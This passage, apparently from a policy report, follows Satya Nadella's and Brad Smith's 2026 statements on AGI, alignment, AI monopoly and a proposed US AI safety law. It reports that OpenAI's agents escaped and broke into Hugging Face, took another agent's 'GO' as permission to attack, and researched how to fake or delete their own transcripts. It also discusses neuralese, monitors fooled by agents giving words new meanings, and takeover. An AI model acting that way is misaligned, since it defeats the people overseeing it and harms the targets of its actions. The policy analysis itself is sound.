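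In the June post, Nadella also pointed to a weakness in his growth test, which does not measure who gets the gains. In a passage that Glenn Lockwood reproduced on a personal website, Nadella recalled an earlier upheaval in which "the GDP numbers looked fine on the surface" but the displacement was real.

Nadella had been less worried about model developers in late 2025. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella explains the AGI "Winner's Curse"* reported his view that the platform, not the frontier model, would capture AI's value. The Decoder suggested that models were becoming interchangeable more slowly than he had hoped. OpenAI and Anthropic were also selling sets of products built around their models, which makes it harder for customers to switch. This is a plausible explanation for his increased worry, though Nadella did not give it himself.

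He described his remedy in more detail to a Stanford class. According to Xu Chao's *微软CEO纳德拉：AI时代护城河不在模型，而在公司独有的学习回路*, which the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn published in early July, he said a company that only consumed general-purpose models might not keep its value. He said a company should build a "hill-climbing machine", a private set of tests and a training environment in which any model can practice the company's own work. Microsoft planned to sell this as a service. Its office software would observe how employees handle work such as hiring and write tests from what they do. The customer would own the data and the results but would still depend on Microsoft to run the service.

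### The September reply to Amodei

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over many of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

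Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, but he did not propose that they stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, as some banks do for their supervisors. Amodei also wanted AI companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian countries.

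Nadella replied on X on September 13. He wrote that AI was "not worth pursuing" unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. He welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" and the proposal for embedded evaluators. But he said "a handful of entities" must not control the process, and he wanted other countries, industries and universities to take part.

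The last condition addresses a problem with Amodei's plan. If the leading developers agree among themselves how fast to go, they may also protect their lead over everyone else. Including more parties would make protecting that lead harder, but it would probably also slow agreement, and Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

Nadella also wanted open models to thrive alongside closed ones. This is hard to combine with guaranteed human control, because a developer cannot shut down the copies that other people run. A company could reasonably publish weaker models and withhold the most dangerous ones, but someone would have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

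The next day, Microsoft published more specific rules in a 37-page draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu (*微软开始强调“人类控制权”*, 2026), Microsoft's models must let people interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must not expand their own goals. Microsoft also said it would give up some generality and autonomy to avoid building a superintelligence that could get around its safety limits.

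Smith's safety brake would work from outside an AI system, whereas these rules describe how the model itself should behave. Microsoft therefore has to train its models to follow the rules and check that they do, including when a model has a reason to break them. The code also covers only models that Microsoft develops, and many of its customers use models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Endicott (2026) reported on September 28 that Nadella had said of the AI industry, "I think we are way too self-obsessed," and that ordinary people wanted to see AI's benefits. This complaint, made later that month, was closer to what he had said in Davos.

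### "Superintelligence" and the admission about alignment

In an interview published on October 21, Semafor's Reed Albergotti asked Nadella about the renaming of AI as "SI". Nadella answered that the president of the United States had named it and that it was "as good a name as anything", according to Quasim (2026), in *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks*. American Bazaar reported on November 3 that he had defended the word "superintelligence", but his answer showed more indifference than support, and it does not show that he thought superintelligence had arrived.

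More importantly, Nadella said that making models larger had worked far better than he could have imagined in 2018, but that "alignment seems elusive". Constantin (2026) recounts in *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* that he also told the podcast 20VC that month that he had been wrong to expect alignment to come with scale. If alignment had improved with scale, the most capable models would also have been the safest, and there would have been much less reason to slow down.

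Nadella compared AI models to employees who could misuse their access to a company's secrets. He wanted companies to put controls outside the model and to use several models instead of trusting one. If two monitors each miss one attack in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one attack in a hundred. But models trained on similar data may miss the same attacks, in which case the second monitor adds little. In October he called for an emergency brake on AI.

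### "AGI-pilled" at Ignite

Nadella called himself "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will change almost everything, in mid-November at a roundtable with reporters after his speech at Microsoft's Ignite conference in San Francisco. He immediately qualified the term. According to the Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), he was AGI-pilled "in the sense that at an economy level" he was asking how politics and the economy would be organized around AGI. He did not say when AGI would arrive.

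A reporter had asked about Anthropic's new office products, which compete with Microsoft's. Nadella replied that it was strange and narrow to see this only as a contest between technology companies, and made a much larger argument:

1. A model learns from everything it sees, so the model with the most customers learns the most.
2. It learns what employees know, and "all of human capital collapses into token capital".
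3. The model can then enter any industry, such as health care or finance, and could even "take over the government".
4. One firm is left, and everyone else becomes "some affiliate of Anthropic".
5. An economy with "only capital" and no labor cannot support a democracy.

Nadella called the idea of a single remaining firm a "Marxist sort of view". Karl Marx wrote in *Capital* that the concentration of capital would reach its limit when one capitalist or one company owned all of it. Nadella was describing what could happen if nobody prevented it, and he gave no probability.

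### Would one model lead to one firm?

The first step requires the developer to collect data and train the model on it, because a model's weights do not normally change while a customer uses it. The leading developers' standard terms for business customers have generally ruled this out unless the customer agrees. Such terms would protect the insurer's corrections as long as the developer kept its promise. But the developer could hire retired claims inspectors to teach its model the same skill, so a contract might only delay the loss.

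More data also may not give one developer a decisive lead. If a model makes 7% fewer errors each time its developer doubles the relevant data, a developer with ten times as much data as its rival would have a model that makes about 79 errors for every 100 the rival's model makes. A hospital might pay a lot for that difference, but a company that wants meeting summaries might choose the cheaper model. The rival would find it much harder to catch up if the better model also sped up its developer's research, the process that worried Amodei.

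Even if models learn everything employees know, their developers may not keep the value. Three developers with equally good models would compete on price, and most of the gain would go to their customers. Nadella's second step therefore holds only if one model stays well ahead of the others. In 2025 he argued that corporate buyers would insist on several suppliers, and at the roundtable he did not explain why they would stop.

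A developer whose model understands medicine would still need licenses, buildings and people to do the physical work before it could run a hospital, and it would be liable for mistakes. It could buy hospitals or rent its model to them, but regulators could block the purchases. The most important question is whether they would act in time. The US government sued to break up the telephone company AT&T in 1974, but the breakup took effect ten years later, and an AI company could become very powerful in that time.

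The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because it is often cheaper to manage work inside a company than to bargain over each piece of it in a market. In his theory, one firm does not do everything because a firm stops growing when the next task costs more to manage than to buy. Downes, who writes about education and technology, relays a comparison between this theory and Nadella's June post. AI could favor large firms by letting one head office manage a million projects, but it could also find suppliers and negotiate contracts so cheaply that small companies could do what only large ones do now.

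Nadella's remark about taking over the government differs from the rest because a company that controls the government can ignore licenses and competition law. He spoke of the model taking over, not its owner. This would be a corporate seizure of power if the owner directed the model, but if the model acted on its own, people would have lost control of AI and the owner would be in danger too.

### Can democracy survive without labor?

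Nadella said nobody could win an election in a democracy if there were only capital and no labor. Taken literally, this is a reason to expect voters to stop capital from replacing labor, much like the "rate limiter" he described in 2025. The Verge understood him to be talking about the end of democracy, which is a stronger claim because it requires voters to fail to stop this.

Some evidence supports the stronger claim. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. One likely reason is that a government with oil money depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less need to please them. A government that got its money from one AI company might be in a similar position. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions matter a lot.

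Taxing the owners of AI could replace the lost wages. If AI raised owners' share of income to 95% and left workers with 5%, a tax of about 58% on the owners' income, paid out to everyone, would bring the public's total back to roughly 60%, about labor's share today. The tax would be hard to collect if the owners could move their money abroad or had already captured the legislature. Voters would have a much better chance of passing it while most of them still had jobs and could strike.

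Nadella's remedy does not solve this problem. If every company owns its own learning loop, no single developer can absorb them all, but each company could still use its AI to replace its staff. The country would have thousands of competing firms and hardly any labor, which by Nadella's account is not an economy. Downes objected that Nadella was thinking about the people who own companies and treating everyone else as merely "human capital". This is somewhat unfair to Nadella, who did worry about workers losing out, but it is a good criticism of his remedy. To protect workers, he would also need something like taxes on capital or employee ownership of the AI.

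### A competitor's warning

Microsoft competes with the developers Nadella warned about. In November 2025 it set up its own superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had capped how much computation it could use to train a model until the terms changed the month before. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" in an interview with Fortune (2025). The team wants to build "humanist superintelligence" that stays under human control. In the team's founding statement, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI admits that nobody knows what might emerge from systems that keep improving themselves.

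Microsoft also profits from its competitors. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so if OpenAI became the only firm left, Microsoft's shareholders would own a large part of it. They would gain much less if that firm were Anthropic, in which Microsoft has also invested. Nadella used Anthropic as his example at Ignite, but he had been asked about Anthropic, so not much can be inferred from the choice.

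Commentators noticed how well the June argument suited Microsoft. The Decoder wrote that the concentration Nadella feared was the kind "Microsoft usually claims for itself". Many companies already keep their documents, email and access permissions in Microsoft's software, and would find it hard to leave. In the newsletter essay *Satya's Convenient Truth*, Ojha wrote that the line "a frontier without an ecosystem is not stable" was an excellent one for Microsoft's chief executive, because ecosystems are Microsoft's business, but thought Nadella was probably right. Lockwood was less impressed by the call to spread the value widely, writing, "This is not how capitalism works."

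Nadella's commercial interest explains why he emphasizes this danger, but it does not make the danger less real. Battelle Media read the June post as a rebuke to OpenAI and Anthropic from someone who feared that they would take Microsoft's business too. That fear gives Microsoft good reason to study the threat closely, but less reason to notice that its own remedy would leave customers dependent on Microsoft.

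### The December essay on two frontiers

On December 6 Nadella published "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence" on LinkedIn. The frontiers are building intelligence and building with it. According to Constantin, Nadella wrote about the first that developers do not understand well enough how to keep models safe as they scale them, and that this matters more as AI moves into cyberattacks, cryptography and biology. Nadella called the argument over pacing "the right debate to have".

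He spent most of the essay on the second frontier, the cost of getting a result. He wrote that today's models are capable enough for much everyday office work, so a company should ask "how much intelligence the task is worth". He took this idea from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that each further search for information brings a smaller return. One of Nadella's examples was a small program that decides within milliseconds whether a request needs a large model.

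In an example with invented prices, a company has 1,000 requests, and using a large model costs 10 cents for each, or $100 in total. If a small model handles 800 easy requests at half a cent each and the large model handles the rest, the bill falls to $24. But if 20 of the 800 turn out to be too hard for the small model, and each mistake costs $5 to fix, the total rises to $124, more than using the large model for everything. Cheap models are therefore best where mistakes cost little or someone can quickly catch them.

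The essay weakens the argument Nadella had made at Ignite three weeks earlier, because the developer of the best model cannot easily take over all office work if a cheap model is good enough for most of it. Both positions can be true if the best model matters mainly for tasks such as drug research, where there is always a better answer to find. A company that dominated those tasks could still become enormously powerful, but other firms would survive.

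### What changed in Nadella's position

| Question | Before June 2026 | June to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might capture most of AI's value? | Platforms, with large gains for users | A few model developers, unless other companies own their learning loops |
| What could happen to human work? | People would move on to a "third thing" | Human capital could collapse into capital that AI companies own |
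| What should limit AI's development or use? | Mainly liability law and voters | Also deliberate pacing, with outside evaluators |
| How should people judge AI? | Economic growth and wide use | Wide use and the cost of useful results |

Nadella now accepts that AGI could reorder the economy and politics, an idea he resisted when Patel compared people to horses. He has also admitted that he was wrong about alignment. But he has not withdrawn his 2025 complaint about "benchmark hacking", said that AGI exists, or predicted when it will arrive.

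Nadella's main concern was still diffusion, or whether people outside the AI companies would benefit from the technology. At Ignite, after saying that he did not think AI models were conscious, he said the most important issue was how to "ensure that an economy can diffuse this technology broadly".

Nadella described monopoly more fully than any other danger, even though he had said in September that AI outside human control was not worth building. Measures against one danger can make the other worse. If a government split a dominant AI company into five, no single owner could absorb the economy, but officials would have to ensure that five competing developers kept their models under control.

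## Smith asks for a legal power to stop dangerous models, October to December 2026

In October 2026, while Nadella was admitting that alignment "seems elusive", Smith was campaigning for safety laws. He said that AI faced fewer safety rules than milk or washing machines (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*), and called for global rules that included an emergency brake for developers. He also wanted to require companies to report incidents (Sunil, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*). Digital Journal's *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards* (2026) quoted him on October 13 telling industry and governments to "act with urgency".

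The comparison with milk is only partly fair. No federal law in the United States required safety tests for AI models, but since January California had required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, and the European Union had a similar rule. Milk is also much easier to regulate, because nobody has a safety test for AI models as simple as counting the bacteria in a milk sample. Pasteurized Grade A milk fails if it has more than 20,000 bacteria per milliliter.

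Nadella also urged an emergency brake, as Leong (2026) reported in *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI*. His support matters because he decides what Microsoft builds and sells. He went further than he had in February 2025, when he expected liability law to keep companies from using AI they could not control. A brake should work before the point at which courts usually act, which is after someone has been harmed.

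On December 8 Smith published an essay, "AI safety can't wait", on Microsoft's official blog, with a longer paper, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026). He released them before a discussion with members of the new Congress, according to The Daily Chronicle's *‘Evading human control’* (2026). He wanted Congress to pass a bipartisan safety law in the first half of 2027 and to let the government stop the release of a model it considered too dangerous.

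### Escaped agents, cyberattacks and weak encryption

"AI is slipping beyond our control," Smith wrote. *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said AI systems had defied instructions in 2026 and cyberattacks using AI had taken down services. Microsoft's paper also cites the "loss-of-control incidents" of the previous six months, which include the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

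These incidents prove that developers can lose control of an agent, but "slipping" implies that control is getting worse, which is harder to show because companies ran far more agents in 2026 than before. If the number of agents grows fivefold while incidents double, incidents per agent fall by 60%. Smith could still be right about the danger, because a more capable agent can do more damage each time it escapes.

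The cyberattacks are evidence of a different problem, the criminal use of AI. ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026) reports that attacks and outages disrupted government agencies, banks, travel and communications in the month before the essay. Only some had a known link to AI agents, and the Canadian government said an attack on its networks was "suspected" to be AI-assisted. An AI that does what a criminal wants is under human control, so stopping it takes different measures from stopping an agent that ignores its instructions.

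Smith's third reason was encryption, the mathematics that keeps payments, passwords and messages secret. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), released on December 5, reported that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

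The US National Security Agency had already warned that discoveries by AI companies posed "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Microsoft joined other technology companies in urging organizations to adopt newer encryption quickly.

The encryption findings are Smith's best evidence for checking models before release. Organizations take years to replace their encryption, and a criminal can copy encrypted files now and read them once someone can break the encryption. If a company had sold a model before anyone knew it could find these weaknesses, attackers might have found them at the same time as the banks.

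Smith also argued that companies competing for customers cannot regulate themselves, and wrote that the industry "will not save itself", according to ABC News. In September, executives of six leading AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety standards at the urging of President Trump, who called them "morally binding". A company that broke the standards might damage its reputation, but no official could make it stop. Voluntary restraint still had some value, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently delayed advanced models over safety concerns without a law requiring it.

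Smith had sounded much calmer in late 2023, when he told The Canadian Press that Microsoft saw no risk of an existential threat from AI "over the next decade", according to Global News. That appears to be the closest he has come to giving a public estimate of catastrophic risk, and it was very low. Three years later he wrote that the world was "gripped by a fatalism that puts humanity at risk", a line that Bowden (2026) put in the headline of *Microsoft says "AI is evading human control"*. He described the danger differently but gave no new estimate.

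Smith's case for acting early hardly changed. In 2023 he said, "let's solve this problem before the problem arrives," and in December 2026 he said, "The best time to act is before accidents happen."

### Government testing and the power to halt a release

Smith's plan has five steps: government testing, legal limits on the most dangerous abilities, customer checks, a better response to incidents, and international cooperation. The power to halt a model is part of the testing step.

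Under Microsoft's proposal, Congress would give an executive branch agency legal authority to set safety standards. A company that wanted to release a model at what Microsoft calls the "true frontier" would have to submit to the agency's tests. Smaller models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would be exempt, according to *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026). Microsoft wanted to exempt open-weight models to spare smaller developers rules they could not meet.

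If the agency judged a model too dangerous, it could "halt and delay" the release. The paper's executive summary describes a more gradual set of powers, which Congress would create in advance. The government would start by asking for more information, tests and safeguards. If necessary, it could go as far as restricting a company's computing power or "permitting stronger public control".

Suppose a company finishes a model in March and plans to release it in April. Government testers find that it can discover serious flaws in hospital software. The agency could first limit access to the makers of that software, so they could fix the flaws, and require the company to monitor how they used the model. It could then delay the general release until most hospitals had installed the fixes. A halt would be necessary only if neither step made the model safe enough.

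Starting with the milder measures also makes sense because the tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose 10 of 200 frontier models are too dangerous to release, and the tests flag 90% of those and 10% of the safe ones. They would flag 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones. An agency that halted every flagged model would mostly stop safe ones, and one dangerous model would still get through.

Smith compared the agency to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the FDA can stop a company in two different ways. A new drug cannot go on sale until the FDA approves it, so the company must wait for the review to finish, which normally takes about ten months. A company that wants to test a drug on people for the first time can usually begin 30 days after applying, even if the FDA has not finished its review, unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold".

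A ten-month review would be very long for AI, since developers often replace their best model sooner. A power like the clinical hold would cause less delay, but the agency would have to finish its tests before the deadline. Smith urged the government to hire more AI safety experts, whom it would need under either system.

The government had already stopped models without such a law. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again by July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In July, according to Stan's *Brad Smith* (2026), Smith complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules. His proposal would therefore both expand the government's power and set clear limits on it.

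Whether the limits work depends partly on who runs the agency. In 2023 Smith supported licensing under "an independent oversight body". In 2026 he asked for an executive agency, which a president can usually influence more easily than an independent body. An administration could use the power to punish a company it disliked, or leave it unused to help one it favored. Congress could make both harder by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and allowing quick appeals to a court, although secret findings about weapons or encryption would be hard to publish.

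A more basic problem is that a power over releases would not have prevented the incidents Smith cited. OpenAI had not released the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, and the encryption discoveries also came from unreleased models. Halting a model's release protects the public from customers who might misuse it. But if the company can keep using the model for its own research indefinitely, the halt does little to stop the model from escaping or the company from becoming too powerful. The other parts of Microsoft's plan matter more for those dangers.

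### Codebreaking and self-improvement in government hands

Smith wanted to keep two kinds of AI away from private companies altogether. One was AI designed to break encryption. The other was AI that builds ever more capable AI on its own, with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. These limits would depend on what a company was doing, so they could apply long before it released anything.

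The ban on codebreaking is hard to draft. Anthropic and OpenAI described discoveries made while testing models, and a general model that turns out to be good at mathematics is not "designed to break encryption". A ban limited to purpose-built applications might therefore miss the kind of discovery that alarmed the National Security Agency, while a ban on every model that *could* break encryption might cover most future frontier models.

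Private researchers also make encryption safer by attacking it. In 2022 two researchers at a Belgian university broke SIKE, a candidate for the new American standards, in about an hour on a single processor core. Because they published the attack, the government did not adopt a weak standard. Government laboratories might find more flaws if they alone could use AI for such work, but an intelligence agency could be tempted to keep a useful flaw secret. A license for defensive research would preserve some of the benefit of private work if it required researchers to report flaws to the people who could fix them.

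Microsoft's paper is more cautious about bans than the essay. It proposes an "evidence-based conversation" about whether the most dangerous abilities should be off-limits, and limits on AI research that become stricter as AI does more of it without people. Research that people direct with AI's help could continue. This is more workable than a ban on self-improvement with "unlimited" computing power, which a company could obey by setting itself an enormous limit. "Meaningful" oversight also needs a definition, because a manager who approves each new model after reading a one-page summary is providing some oversight but would probably not notice a dangerous change.

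One of the paper's conditions is that people must be able to monitor the agents. Microsoft would require this before agents get more autonomy in research, as Baronchelli (2026) explains in *Neuralese in plain English*. The paper also calls for evidence of agents' actions that doesn't depend on their own accounts. It notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts.

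Smith was particularly worried about "neuralese", AI reasoning or communication that people cannot read. Axios published an article about it on the same day as his essay, *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026). Neuralese would make monitoring harder, but people can lose control of AI without it. OpenAI's agents wrote at least some of their messages in ordinary English, including the "GO" that one agent took as permission to attack.

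Baronchelli points out that plain English can mislead too, because agents that work together can give ordinary words new meanings. Suppose a group of agents first uses "tidy up" to mean deleting temporary files, then gradually extends it to deleting records of failed tests. A person reading their messages would see nothing suspicious. To catch this, the monitor would also have to compare the messages with the files that disappeared, which is a good reason to keep records the agents cannot change.

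Smith went further on CNBC, suggesting that by 2029 or 2030 the most powerful computing might belong "in a national lab rather than at a company like Microsoft", Amazon's AWS or Anthropic, Constantin reported. In the essay, he asked legislators to consider limiting how much computing private companies use at the absolute frontier.

The suggestion has a precedent in the American national laboratories that design the country's nuclear weapons. A laboratory does not have to release a product before its competitors, so it could stop when something went wrong. But it could still race against another country's laboratory, and putting the strongest AI under one government would give that government the kind of concentrated power that Nadella feared in companies. Smith included Microsoft among the companies that might have to give up the computing, which makes the suggestion look less self-serving,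 although a laboratory might rent some data centers from Microsoft.

### Checks on customers and controls on agents

Mills describes the third step as a requirement for cloud providers that sell "frontier-scale" computing, meaning enough to train or run the most powerful models. Microsoft's paper would also require checks on anyone who gets special access to a model's high-risk abilities, for example through a version that helps find software flaws. An ordinary chatbot user would not normally trigger either requirement.

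A provider would have to identify the buyer, find out who ultimately controlled the access, and look for signs of misuse afterward. Finding out who controlled the access matters because a banned company could buy computing through a harmless-looking subsidiary. A buyer might also split an order for 100,000 chips among ten providers so that no single order looked unusual, and each provider would need to know about the other nine orders to notice. Microsoft's paper proposes common standards between countries and protected ways to share information. These could help, but competitors would have to tell one another or a regulator about their customers.

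These checks extend the "know your customer" rules Microsoft proposed in 2023, and like those rules, they would not cover a downloaded model running on a private computer. Open-weight models are also exempt from the government tests that might have revealed their capabilities.

The paper also proposes that every agent have its own identity, a person or organization responsible for it, a defined purpose, and only the permissions its task requires. Controls outside the model would enforce these limits. An agent that prepares invoices could then read a company's orders but not its source code, whatever its model tried to do. In the Hugging Face incident, such controls might have stopped one agent from accepting another's permission, if the software had required approval from the responsible person.

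For high-consequence systems, Microsoft also wants a safety brake that can pause, isolate or end unauthorized activity, and that people control from outside the system and test in advance. It resembles the 2023 brake, but it could apply to an agent in an office network as well as to AI that runs a power grid. Isolation is a useful addition because cutting an agent's connections preserves the evidence of what it was doing.

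### Incident reports and cooperation between countries

The fourth step would make companies report certain critical incidents to the government. Microsoft separates this duty from voluntary reports of near misses and newly discovered flaws, which would have legal protection. The distinction is sensible because a company that fears a lawsuit might not mention a near miss. American aviation has a similar system, in which airlines have to report serious accidents and pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential program that NASA runs.

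How much the government learns would depend on how the law defines a critical incident. If the duty to report applied only after someone suffered damage, OpenAI would not have had to report in May, when its agents had reached the internet but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. A rule that covered any unauthorized escape from a sandbox would have given the government almost two months' more warning. It would also produce many reports about harmless errors, so the agency would need enough staff to find the important ones.

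Microsoft also wants governments to prepare for abilities that have already spread. Governments would help repair important open-source software faster, give defenders access to AI tools, and strengthen the screening of DNA companies' customers and the genetic sequences they order, which is meant to keep those companies from supplying someone who wants to build a dangerous virus. These measures do not depend on stopping a particular model, so they would help even when the threat comes from an open-weight or foreign developer.

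The fifth step is for governments to make their tests comparable and prepare together for serious incidents. If the United States and Britain used equivalent methods, a company might need only one set of tests for both. The executive summary does not propose a joint power to halt models, so each government would decide for itself, and a model halted in one country might be on sale in another the same day.

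### How the brakes of 2023 and 2026 differ

Press reports on both proposals use the word "brake", but Smith's 2026 plan contains two different ones.

| | Safety brake, 2023 | Safety brake, 2026 | Halt authority, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | An AI system that runs critical infrastructure | Unauthorized activity by a high-consequence AI system | The release of a frontier model |
| Who uses it | The infrastructure operator, with the data center as a backup | People or controls outside the AI system | A government agency |
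| When | While the system is running | While the system is running | Before release |
| Main danger | A fault that causes a blackout or similar harm | An agent that exceeds its permissions | Dangerous abilities spreading to many users |

The legal power to stop a model is closer to the licensing that Smith supported in 2023 than to his safety brakes, because a regulator that can refuse a license can also prevent a release. Reuters similarly wrote that his new recommendation was in line with his earlier statements. The biggest changes are the proposed limits on what companies may do before release and the possibility of moving some work into government laboratories.

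Smith also had better evidence in 2026 than in 2023, when few AI systems needed the brakes he proposed. In its new paper, Microsoft calls once-hypothetical risks "concrete", which is fair for escaped agents and for AI that finds weaknesses in encryption. But nobody had yet shown that an AI system could take lasting control away from people.

### Support and the mid-2027 deadline

Several influential people already wanted something similar. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for stronger regulation in June. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic Caucus, was preparing an AI safety bill with a "kill switch", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft President Joins Industry Calls for AI Safety Guardrails* (2026). They did not necessarily endorse Smith's version. A kill switch might stop a model already running, and Congress would have to decide whether it wanted that, a power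 over releases, or both.

The agent incidents and the encryption warning were already public and are enough to explain the essay. Some people online still took it as a sign that Microsoft had seen something frightening. Raw Story's *Microsoft sends shivers online with 'insane' AI admission* (2026) quoted one reaction, "Looks like that scared them," in its headline.

Congress would have to move quickly to pass a law by the middle of 2027, about six months after the start of its new session. It had never passed the licensing framework that Smith supported in 2023. According to Constantin, Smith told the Financial Times that lawmakers seemed resigned to an AI "catastrophe", which suggests he did not expect a law to pass easily.

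Smith wanted Congress to act before an equivalent disaster in AI, but the history of his chosen model, the FDA, is discouraging. Congress began considering a stronger drug law in 1933 but did not pass it until June 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people the previous fall. The law required companies, for the first time, to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

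Congress could meet the deadline more easily by passing the plan in parts. Requiring incident reports and funding government testers would take fewer difficult definitions than banning self-improvement. After a year of reports, an agency would also know more about when to halt a model. But Woodrow Hartzog's 2023 warning about half measures suggests a risk that legislators would stop after those first steps.

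### Would the rules shut out smaller rivals?

Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accused Microsoft of "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". GeekWire had raised the same worry about licensing in 2023. The worry was more convincing then, because the 2023 plan would have required licenses for data centers as well as models.

The exemptions are a good answer to most of the charge. A startup that trains a small model would not have to submit it to the government, and neither would a developer that publishes its weights. The costs of testing would fall mainly on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the strongest models and can afford them. If anything, a limit on computing at the frontier could help Microsoft's model developers catch up with larger rivals, although Microsoft would also lose money as a shareholder in OpenAI.

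Smaller companies could still suffer in other ways. A new cloud provider that sells frontier-scale computing would have to investigate its customers, which would cost a small company proportionally more. A startup whose model suddenly reached the frontier would face government testing just when it became a serious competitor. Congress could remove much of this disadvantage, without exempting dangerous models, by paying for the tests and setting a deadline for them.

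The exemptions are a more serious problem for safety than for competition. As the frontier advances, an ability dangerous enough to justify halting a model in 2027 may be common in 2028. Suppose the government halts a model because it can break into hospital networks, and nine months later a smaller company builds one with the same ability. Other models are stronger by then, so the new one is below the frontier and nobody has to test it. The hospitals are safe only if they repaired their networks during those nine months.

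In its paper, Microsoft accepts that powerful abilities will spread and asks governments and industry to use the delay to strengthen their defenses. This plan is reasonable for software flaws, which people can often fix in months, but less reassuring for biology, because people can't install a patch against a new virus.

The exemption for open-weight models is even harder to defend if it covers all of them. It might not matter much in most years, because open-weight models have usually been weaker than the best closed ones. But a developer that built the world's most capable model and planned to publish its weights would avoid the test that a company selling access to the same model had to pass, even though publishing weights is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

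Congress could avoid this by basing exemptions on what a model can do rather than how its developer distributes it. Most open-weight developers and most smaller companies would remain exempt. Any model with a listed dangerous ability would need testing, even if it was no longer the strongest. The agency would have to update the list. It would also have to find a cheap first test, because fully examining every small model would bring back the burden Microsoft wanted to avoid.

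### Does Microsoft follow its own rules?

Endicott also said the five proposals revealed "glaring double standards". Microsoft cannot fully follow some of them yet, because it cannot submit to a mandatory test that does not exist or be halted by an agency that lacks the power to do so. The paper describes what Microsoft is doing to expand testing, prevent misuse and preserve human control, but these are the company's own accounts.

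Smith could also reply that one company loses by acting alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying a model for three months would cost Microsoft $2 billion because customers would move to a competitor. If a law made every company wait, few customers would move, and the delay might cost only $300 million. Microsoft could then honestly oppose a delay for itself alone and support one for everybody. Smith makes the same argument when he claims that companies cannot regulate themselves while they compete for customers.

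That reply does not excuse Microsoft from taking easier measures. It could publish reports of serious incidents, let outside evaluators test its strongest models before release, and promise to delay the release if they found a serious danger. It could also apply the customer checks in its own data centers and let an auditor confirm that it did. None of this would require an act of Congress, and customers would be unlikely to leave because of it.

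Microsoft can follow the rule on agents' identities and profit from it. In 2025 it introduced Entra Agent ID, a product that gives an AI agent its own identity so that a company can track it and limit its access. A law that required such identities would probably bring Microsoft more customers. The rule is still sensible, but Congress should let companies meet it with any product that works, including a free one.

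## Whether the contract shaped what the executives said

In February 2025, Nadella mocked AI companies for declaring AGI milestones themselves. At the time, such a declaration by OpenAI's board could have reduced Microsoft's rights. In November 2026, more than six months after the companies apparently dropped the AGI clause, he called himself "AGI-pilled". This timing gives some reason to suspect that the contract shaped what he said about AGI.

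Microsoft had a motive to play down AGI. Directions on Microsoft (2025) wrote in June 2025 that AGI was "not – at all – an abstract question" for Nadella, because much of Microsoft's lead in AI rested on its exclusive access to OpenAI's models. A chief executive in that position would want customers and investors to think that AGI was far off and that declaring it early was absurd, and a test as demanding as 10% growth would help with both.

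But people often believe what it suits them to say. Nadella and Smith also had other reasons to talk as they did, and each reason would lead to a somewhat different pattern of statements.

### What each explanation predicts

If the contract shaped their statements, the two men would have been most dismissive of AGI in 2024 and most of 2025, when a declaration that it had been achieved seemed likely and would have hurt Microsoft most. They would have attacked such declarations in particular. Their tone would have softened after October 2025, when Microsoft secured OpenAI's models through 2032, and after April 2026 they would have had no reason to set a high bar for what counts as AGI.

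Microsoft's interest in selling AI could also explain much of what the executives said. Businesses pay for work that gets done, so a company that sells them AI will emphasize usefulness over milestones. It would do this before, during and after the clause, so the executives' statements should not change because of April 2026.

Nadella may also simply have believed what he said. If so, he would probably have kept using the growth test after it stopped serving any contractual purpose, and changed his mind only when he had new reasons. If people at Microsoft doubted AGI before 2019, that would also fit this explanation.

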